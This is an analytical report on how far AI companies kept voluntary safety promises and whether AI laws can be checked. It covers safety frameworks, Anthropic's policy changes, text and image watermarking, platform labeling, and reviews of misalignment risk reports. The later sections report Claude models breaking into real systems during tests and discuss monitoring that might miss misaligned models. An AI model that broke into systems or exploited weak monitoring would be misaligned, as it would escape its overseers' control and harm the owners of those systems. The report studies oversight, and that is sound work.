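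Enforcement was scarce even among the prominent documents. Only about 2 percent of Franklin's broad scores, or three or four out of 168, reached 3, and nearly all belonged to EU laws. Franklin wrote in April 2026, before the Commission gained its powers over advanced models, so the figure would probably be a little higher now. Franklin also found that AI agents acting in the world did not fit any of the 29 categories, because the documents did not yet treat them as a separate risk. The highest scores for alignment and control, 2.3 out of 3, went to safety frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves and can revise without legislative approval. The EU AI Act scored 1.3.

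## Which safety promises AI companies have kept

AI companies have made many safety promises that no law required. Whether they kept those promises is evidence about one part of the critics' argument, that companies do cheap, visible safety work and neglect work that is costly and hidden. Their record is also relevant to the law, because California and New York now legally require one practice that was voluntary, publishing a safety framework.

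Companies have mostly followed the pattern the critics describe. But they have also broken promises that would have been easy to keep, and part of the pattern comes from how researchers measured it.

### Eight promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 had kept them. They used the wording of the promises to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies averaged 53 percent, ranging from 13.3 percent for Apple to 83.3 percent for OpenAI.

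One promise was to protect a model's weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's supervision. For each promise, the table shows the average score and how many of the 16 companies got credit for its most and least fulfilled parts.

| Promise | Average score | Most fulfilled part | Least fulfilled part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance of audio and pictures | 92.2% | Marking pictures (15) | Marking audio (14) |
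| Public reporting | 64% | Describing what models can do (16) | Publishing safety evaluations (5) |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Doing AI safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Sharing information | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | Using outside testers (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
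| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting relevant research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Adding AI to existing reward programs (7) | Setting up new rewards (4) |
| Protecting weights | 22.9% | Storing weights securely (5) | Detecting threats from insiders (2) |

Some of the clearest contrasts are between parts of the same promise. Every company described what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. Every company got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, and membership of a government-run consortium was enough. But only OpenAI and Anthropic, or 12.5 percent of the companies, got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. More companies hired outside testers than tested for every risk on the White House's list, which ran from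 biological weapons to models copying themselves.

Companies also did poorly on some promises that outsiders can easily see being kept. A reward for reporting flaws has to be public, because people can't claim a reward they haven't heard of, yet half the companies scored zero on that promise. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which would be cheap and highly visible. Even OpenAI lost points for not describing its model's limitations and appropriate uses, though a description would have taken only a few pages. Whether a task helps the business may matter as much as whether outsiders can see it.

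The provenance score also looks better than it should. Companies that made no audio or visual models got full marks automatically, so Anthropic scored 100 percent without labeling anything. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still the highest average for any promise, and only Apple scored zero. Six of the eight helped run the coalition behind an industry labeling standard, so they were promising something they already supported. A company also got credit for adding a label even if the label never reached a viewer.

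Under the opposite rule for weight security, a company that developed few models of its own still scored zero unless it published evidence of protecting them. Both rules therefore widened the gap.

A high score also does not show that the promises changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The promises also formally covered only models more powerful than those that existed when the companies signed, so a company with a weaker model could argue that some of the promises did not yet apply.

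### Two scores for weight security

The average score for weight security is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 percent in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir's score. In the score table, Palantir has all three available points, for a total of 11 out of a possible 48 across all companies, or 22.9 percent. According to the text, however, Palantir is one of eleven companies with no points, and no company got full marks. Without Palantir's three points, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7 percent.

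Palantir's overall score also differs between the text (36.7 percent) and the table (47 percent), again by three points out of 30. The paper seems to mix two rounds of scoring and does not explain which is right, but weight security comes last either way.

### What secrecy does to the score

The main objection to the study is that it counts only what companies made public. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. The indicator on sharing information with the government was even harder to satisfy, because it required public evidence of a private exchange. Expensive work done out of public view was bound to score low, so the study may itself show a streetlight effect.

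The lack of public evidence about security work could account for a large part of the gap. The eight companies with audio or visual models averaged 83.9 percent on provenance but only 25 percent on weight security. (Palantir is not one of them, so its disputed score doesn't affect these averages.) Even if these companies protected their weights as reliably as they labeled their content, the whole gap would appear if only about 30 percent of their security work left public evidence, since 0.3 × 83.9 is about 25. The share could plausibly be that low for security work.

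But secrecy can't explain everything. At least one company got credit for each of the three parts of weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something without helping thieves. Secrecy also can't explain the low score on rewards for reporting flaws. When a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers how they had kept their promises, six replied, and the results were similar, with progress on watermarks and testing but less on sharing information. The companies could have kept secrets from the journalist too, though, so their replies are only modest support.

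Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Any constructive step earned credit, even if the company did something else that undermined it.

The study is therefore good evidence of which promises companies show they have kept, but much weaker evidence of which they have broken.

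### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve did and six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, did not. Publishing a document is easy, so those six count against the critics' view that companies keep the easy promises. xAI also counts against it, because it released Grok 4 without the evaluation report that its framework had promised.

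Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They judged only what each framework committed the company to do, not whether the company did it. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

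The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, in which a company says how much risk it will accept and how it will measure whether it has stayed within that limit. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22 percent. None defined acceptable risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm, or set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as users getting past them in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Instead, companies referred to "meaningful" help to an attacker without saying how much help that was.

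A company that copied the best commitments in this area would still score only 39 percent, the lowest such score among the four areas the study covered. That suggests a technical obstacle, because even the most willing company had not worked out what to promise.

On governance, by contrast, the best commitments would earn 75 percent, but the median score was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most did not mention an executive responsible for risk. Other industries have had internal auditors and risk executives for decades, and an outsider can fairly easily check whether a company has an auditor, so the difficulty of measuring AI risk can't explain their absence. More likely, companies prefer not to give anyone the power to block their decisions.

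The frameworks are also relevant to the objection about secrecy. Amazon described how it protects its models in nearly three pages of its framework, including the encryption standards it uses, while xAI said only that it had appropriate security. Amazon has a commercial reason to advertise its security because it sells cloud computing, but its example shows that a company can disclose a good deal publicly.

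SaferAI, which did the assessment, helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

California's SB 53 gives companies a further reason to make vague commitments, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A company that says it "will" stop training in certain circumstances could be fined for continuing, but one that says it "may consider" stopping has made no commitment that a court could enforce.

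### Promises that changed in 2026

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level before it had adequate safeguards. The promise was substantive, and would have been expensive to keep if it ever applied. Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026.

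Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer proved that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- The US political climate had turned against regulation, so the government was not going to require the same precautions of everyone.
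- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organization, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The first reason is consistent with a streetlight effect. But Anthropic also said that when it had been unsure whether a model had crossed an earlier threshold, it had applied the safeguards anyway, at a reasonable cost, so uncertainty alone had not stopped it from keeping its promise. This time, the next set of safeguards was likely to cost more, and Anthropic might have had to pay for them while its competitors did not. Unclear tests contributed indirectly by weakening the case for making every company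 take the same precautions.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its pledge to pause. Anthropic said it had rewritten the policy before its models reached the levels at which the strictest requirements would apply, so it may be more accurate to say that it withdrew the pledge. The distinction matters little to anyone who relied on the pledge, because a pledge to pause is useful only if it is still in place when the company has a lot to lose by pausing.

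A smaller change in May 2025 fits the same pattern. That month, Anthropic applied its stricter security standard for the first time and also narrowed it so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Few outsiders could have checked whether the company could stop such a theft.

Anthropic replaced the pause with disclosure. It now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, sometimes with outside review. It also publishes a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. Within about five weeks, it met the goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which suggests that the goal was not hard. Another goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program. Anthropic had only moderate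 confidence that it would succeed, but in October 2026 it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had done so, almost three months early. Nonbinding goals can apparently lead to real work, although Anthropic both set this goal and judged the result.

OpenAI also began rewriting its framework when it had early evidence, in August 2026, that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the top danger level, for hacking. It was dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If that figure is right, OpenAI committed a lot of computing power to work that outsiders mostly can't see, which the critics' pattern would not predict.

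On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had adequate controls. But Stelling and colleagues had found that OpenAI's framework did not specify how much security would be enough, so outsiders had no fixed standard for judging whether the company kept its promise.

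Even the existence of the team responsible for the framework was disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said it still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which may make such disputes easier to settle.

In late September 2026, six companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These promises mostly concern governance, where the frameworks fell furthest short of what companies already knew how to do. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

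Two months later, on November 30, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's policy no longer specifically required this, so a company can take a visible and probably expensive precaution even after withdrawing its promise to do so. But the delay applies only to the model's release, whereas the old promise also covered development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to slow down but still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

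## Whether provenance labels are easy to make work

Adding a provenance mark to a picture is fairly easy, and AI companies kept their White House promise on provenance better than any of their other promises there. But the mark helps a viewer only if it survives being uploaded to a social media platform, the platform reads it and shows a label, and the label changes how the viewer judges the picture. A law that binds the company making the picture may achieve little if the platform does nothing.

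### Signed notes and hidden signals

An AI tool can attach a note to a file that identifies it as AI-made. The leading standard for such notes comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The tool writes the note into the file's metadata, which is stored alongside the contents. It then computes a short code from the contents and signs the note and the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and if someone changes the contents afterward, the code no longer matches. Camera makers use the same standard to record where a photograph came from.

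The signature shows who issued the note and that nobody has tampered with it, but not that the note is true. Pictures also lose their notes easily, because the note is not part of the image, and a picture without a note could have come from anywhere.

A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound itself, too faint for people to notice. It usually survives copying better than metadata does, though people can damage or remove it too. Detecting it requires knowing the pattern, which companies often keep secret to make the watermark harder to forge or erase.

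Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and colleagues led the drafting of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act's duties on marking and labeling. Companies that sign must generally put both signed metadata and a watermark in AI-generated pictures, audio and video, because neither technique is good enough by itself. The Commission announced the final text in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) on June 10, less than eight weeks before the duties began.

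### How much text a watermark needs

Plain text can't carry metadata, so its provenance label depends entirely on the watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to these probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a signal in these draws.

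Before the model picks each token, the program uses a secret formula and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a favored half and an unfavored half. It then raises the scores of the favored tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. The split depends on the previous token, so a word favored in one place may be unfavored in the next, and readers don't notice the pattern. Someone who knows the formula can recreate each split and count the favored tokens.

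A person who doesn't know the formula will use favored tokens about half the time. In a text of *T* tokens, the number of favored ones, *g*, will therefore average *T*/2, with a standard deviation of √(*T*/4). The test score measures how far the actual count is above that average:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a score above 4 as a detection. Unmarked text gets that high by chance about three times in 100,000.

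Suppose the watermark raises the share of favored tokens from 50 to 65 percent. A 200-token text then has 130 of them, and z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. In a 50-token text with the same share, z is only about 2.1.

| Tokens | Favored tokens (65%) | z | Chance of so high a score in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 1 in 59 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
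| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion |

Lowering the threshold would catch more short marked texts but also falsely flag more human writing. Out of a million texts written by people, a threshold of 4 would falsely flag about 30, and a threshold of 2.1 about 18,000. The lower threshold would still miss nearly half of the marked 50-token texts, because the count varies by chance. Even at 200 tokens, the threshold of 4 would miss about four in ten marked texts.

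Detecting a stronger watermark takes less text. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, 200-token texts had 159.5 favored tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, for example because it was repeating something it had memorized. After "Barack," the next word is almost always "Obama," whether or not the watermark favors it.

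The EU code requires a watermark only in text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. At a 65 percent share, a typical text reaches a score of 4 at 178 tokens, so the minimum is reasonable, but the drafters seem to have chosen it for a different reason. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Bontcheva said watermarks worsen only very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major AI companies. According to the code, detection is less reliable just above the threshold than in very long texts. Many scam messages, product reviews and social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so the code doesn't require watermarks in them.

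### Claude's watermark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) describes the company's text watermark. It is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and doesn't divide the vocabulary into halves. Claude still chooses among words it might have used anyway, but a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can tell from a record of the game that the moves probably came from pi.

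When Google used this watermarking method on part of its Gemini traffic, it found no statistically significant difference in how users rated the responses, although some critics argued that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. The watermark also requires almost no extra computation, because the model doesn't have to produce any extra tokens.

It has much the same limits as the favored-half method. Short passages contain too few choices to give a clear signal, and factual statements and computer code often allow only one right answer. Text that a person wrote and Claude translated can also carry the watermark, so detecting it shows only that Claude was probably involved. The watermark can't show whether another company's AI wrote the text.

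How easy this duty is depends on who is checking. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's signed note. But the text detector was still in private preview in December 2026, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page that Anthropic updates. It was open only to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses. The code allows this restriction because unreliable results could mislead the public.

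Without the watermark key, even a specialist may be unable to tell whether a company has complied. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark using only prompts and answers. A published test worked on models the experimenter had watermarked but did not reliably transfer to Claude, and the planned audit was inconclusive. Text watermarks are easy to add, but most outsiders would struggle to check for them. A regulator with access to the detector could do so fairly easily.

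### What platforms do with the marks

Anyone with an account can check whether a platform labels AI-generated pictures by posting some. Over three weeks in 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The companies that own these platforms had all promised to help users recognize such content. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of the posts, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled only content from its own tool.

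Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images.

IPTC, a standards body for the news media, explained that many of these failures came from mismatched metadata. Google and OpenAI put the provenance information in a C2PA note, while Meta used an older metadata field that IPTC maintains. Instagram apparently read only the older field and LinkedIn only C2PA notes. LinkedIn therefore recognized everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, which would account for its score of about two-thirds. Pinterest read both kinds but missed Google's notes, which were more complex than OpenAI's.

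Solving these problems doesn't require new science. IPTC's managing director said the platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and lacked only the will. IPTC promotes metadata standards, so it has a stake in this, but Meta's record supports the claim. Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition that runs C2PA, yet its AI tool did not appear to add C2PA notes and Instagram did not appear to read them.

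The EU's duties began in August 2026. The following month, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues published an audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled 61 percent of the content that carried standard marks. The platforms also often stripped the marks after upload, so someone who downloaded a picture and posted it elsewhere would be posting an unmarked copy.

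Platforms labelled real deepfakes less often. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for sensitive subjects, and had experts examine 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the posts that the experts judged to be deepfakes, though these posts had a median of 160,000 views. The experts also counted convincing fakes made without AI, which may have lowered the figure. But an audit that uploads properly marked pictures tests the easiest case, and people who want to deceive can choose tools that add no mark.

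EU law is weakest at this point in the chain. The AI Act requires AI companies to mark their systems' output and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, unless they are individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. The Digital Services Act, which covers platforms, lists labels among the measures the largest platforms could take against serious risks, but does not specifically require them. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

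### Checking a picture yourself

A viewer who sees no label may still be able to upload the picture to a detector. The code requires companies that sign its section on marking to provide one, generally for free, and California's labeling law requires one from AI companies with at least a million users. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every image from the company's own tool.

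California's duty was already in force, but the EU had given systems then on sale until December 2 to comply, so some of the missing tools may have appeared since. More detectors would solve only part of the problem, because a detector usually finds only its own company's watermark. Someone with a suspicious picture might have to try a dozen of them. The code gives companies until February 2, 2027, to make their detectors work together, for example by building a shared one or adding a readable marker that shows which detector to use. An earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in pictures, audio and video, but the final version softened this requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields.

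### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels on misleading images reduce belief, but only modestly. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. On average, labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th.

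The labels' effects depended on their wording. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In both experiments, labels stating only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people said they would share or engage with the post. A platform can apply that kind of label automatically when it finds a provenance mark. To warn that an image is misleading, someone has to judge the claim made with it, which is much harder to do for billions of posts.

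Labels on written arguments seem to do less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the label did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they would share it. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 2 points in support.

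*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people in Britain rate a text as less accurate and take less interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for the policy. The label in the American study called the AI an expert, which may explain why it did not lower perceived accuracy. Labels that don't make a text less persuasive haven't necessarily failed, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Labels matter more when a picture or video is presented as evidence that something happened.

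Even then, some of the influence remains. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Viewers given no warning rated his guilt at 2.14 on average, on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). Those warned that the video was a deepfake gave an average of 0.62, and those who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise gave −0.29. The warning removed about 63 percent of the confession's influence. Some viewers still relied on the video even though they believed the warning, but because the official was fictional, they may have been guessing how the story was supposed to go.

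Incorrect labels also do damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely described a real video as a deepfake, the average guilt score fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A platform that labels aggressively to catch more fakes will therefore discredit some genuine evidence.

Incomplete labeling may also lead people to take the absence of a label as a sign that a picture is real. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091. Seeing labels on some posts raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled images by 0.019.

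These figures give a rough idea of how complete labeling has to be. If platforms label a share *c* of fakes, the average change in how authentic a fake looks is −0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*), which is negative only when *c* is above about 17 percent. At the 33 percent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, the change is about −0.017, less than a fifth of the effect of complete labeling. At Instagram's rate in the March audit, 14 percent, labels would make the average fake look very slightly more authentic. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the increase in how authentic unlabeled content looked was smaller, and not statistically significant, for unlabeled fakes considered separately. The increase may also depend on how many labels people see.

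### What the law has added

The AI Act's marking duty was easy to write and takes up only a few lines. The code explains how to comply in much more detail, but it sets no minimum score for passing. Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against their own, and authorities can review the results. Under the code, effectiveness depends on whether people can access a detector and understand its results. A company could therefore comply even if most people who see its pictures never see a label, so compliance figures will be weak evidence of whether the law has reduced deception.

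Legal requirements have made the clearest difference to the marking of text. Major companies were already marking many AI-generated pictures voluntarily, but Anthropic says it introduced its text watermark to comply with the AI Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to Europe, and by December it had added it to many older models. Anthropic counted about 190 organizations that had signed the code, and Indicator counted 82 that had signed the code's section on marking. The duty to offer detectors is also a real addition, although compliance was poor in the first weeks.

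The law's effect on platforms is harder to see. Most labeled more AI-generated content in March 2026 than in October 2025, but the EU and California duties took effect only months later. The later audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues covered different platforms and tools, so its higher figure doesn't show that the law caused further improvement. According to IPTC, Indicator's article on the March audit said that coming laws in California and elsewhere would force platforms to label such content properly. Repeating the March test with the same tools and platforms would better show whether they now do.

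## Whether duties on catastrophic and agentic risk can be checked

An official can check a labeling duty by posting pictures and looking for labels, but no comparable test exists for a duty to keep a powerful model from causing a disaster. A legislature may be prudent to postpone a duty if nobody can tell whether companies have complied with it. But regulators can check several things beyond whether a safety document exists, even if they can't establish that the model is safe. These checks needn't be perfect. In the earlier hypothetical comparison with a labeling rule, the safety requirement was the better choice as long as companies complied with it more than 12 percent of the time.

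### From paperwork to safety

| What the regulator confirms | What it needs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | A web browser | The document may promise very little |
| The company followed a procedure | Logs and access to staff | The procedure may be a poor one |
| A test result is sound | Raw data, the model and expert time | The test may not measure the danger |
| The model is safe | Evidence about every situation the model will meet | No known method supplies this |

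An official can confirm in minutes that a document exists. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. An official who only confirmed that the framework was online would have had no reason to question its provisions.

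Whether a company follows its own procedures is harder for outsiders to check, and sometimes for the company itself. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company had not noticed the lapse earlier and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk upward.

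An inspector with access to the logs could have caught that lapse by checking a small random sample. If only 1 percent of the exchanges were unfiltered, a sample of 300 would have included at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Sampling works much less well for rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Preparing for an outside review by METR helped it find the fourth, from January, because while gathering material to share in August it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts.

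Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An inspector who read a million of the 481 million at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding any of the four. Inspectors looking for rare misconduct by AI agents will therefore need automated searches, and will have to check that the searches cover all the records.

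Judging a test result takes more expertise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no," an error anyone with the raw data could have spotted. It also objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk, and making that objection takes some knowledge of surveys. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

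Experts can also examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer helped much because the models had reached the top of the scale.

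A law could deal with such a dispute, even if the test remained hard to interpret, by assigning the burden of proof. If a company had to apply safeguards unless it could show that its model was below the threshold, it would have to apply them after an inconclusive test. If the regulator instead had to show that the model was above the threshold, the company could carry on without them after the same result.

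Showing that a model is safe is harder still. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, a model that carried out 100 million tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the tasks people will give the model, which nobody can guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

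### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

A company can also argue for safety by combining several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Its eight main claims concern what the models could do unnoticed, how likely they are to have dangerous aims, and whether safeguards such as monitoring would prevent harm. Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February.

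Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after hearing its comments.

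Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That is reassuring about July's models but will become less so as models improve, so a regulator that accepted the argument once would need to review it again for each much stronger model.

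Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company's finding of low risk is weak evidence if its methods would often miss a high risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods produce a finding of low risk 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, but also 60 percent of the time when it is high, that finding reduces the chance of high risk only to about 6.6 percent. If the methods missed a high risk just 5 percent of the time, the same finding would reduce it to about 0.6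 percent.

A legal duty to prove that a model is safe might therefore have forced a regulator in 2026 to block a model that was probably harmless, because Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not proved it. A duty to submit the argument to qualified reviewers is much more practical. Three people who read one report found specific weaknesses that Anthropic could fix.

### Who gets to look

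Reviewers have since gained better access. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis. But Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted evidence.

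Readers therefore have to trust METR, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

These objections are mostly about legal authority, which legislatures can grant. Anthropic's concern about competitors doesn't justify withholding evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. The European Commission already has the power to demand access to models. Outside reviewers can also get access to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.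 The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix, and it would hinder a law that immediately required such reviews of every developer.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Regulators can't review every model this closely, so several laws select models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications). California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

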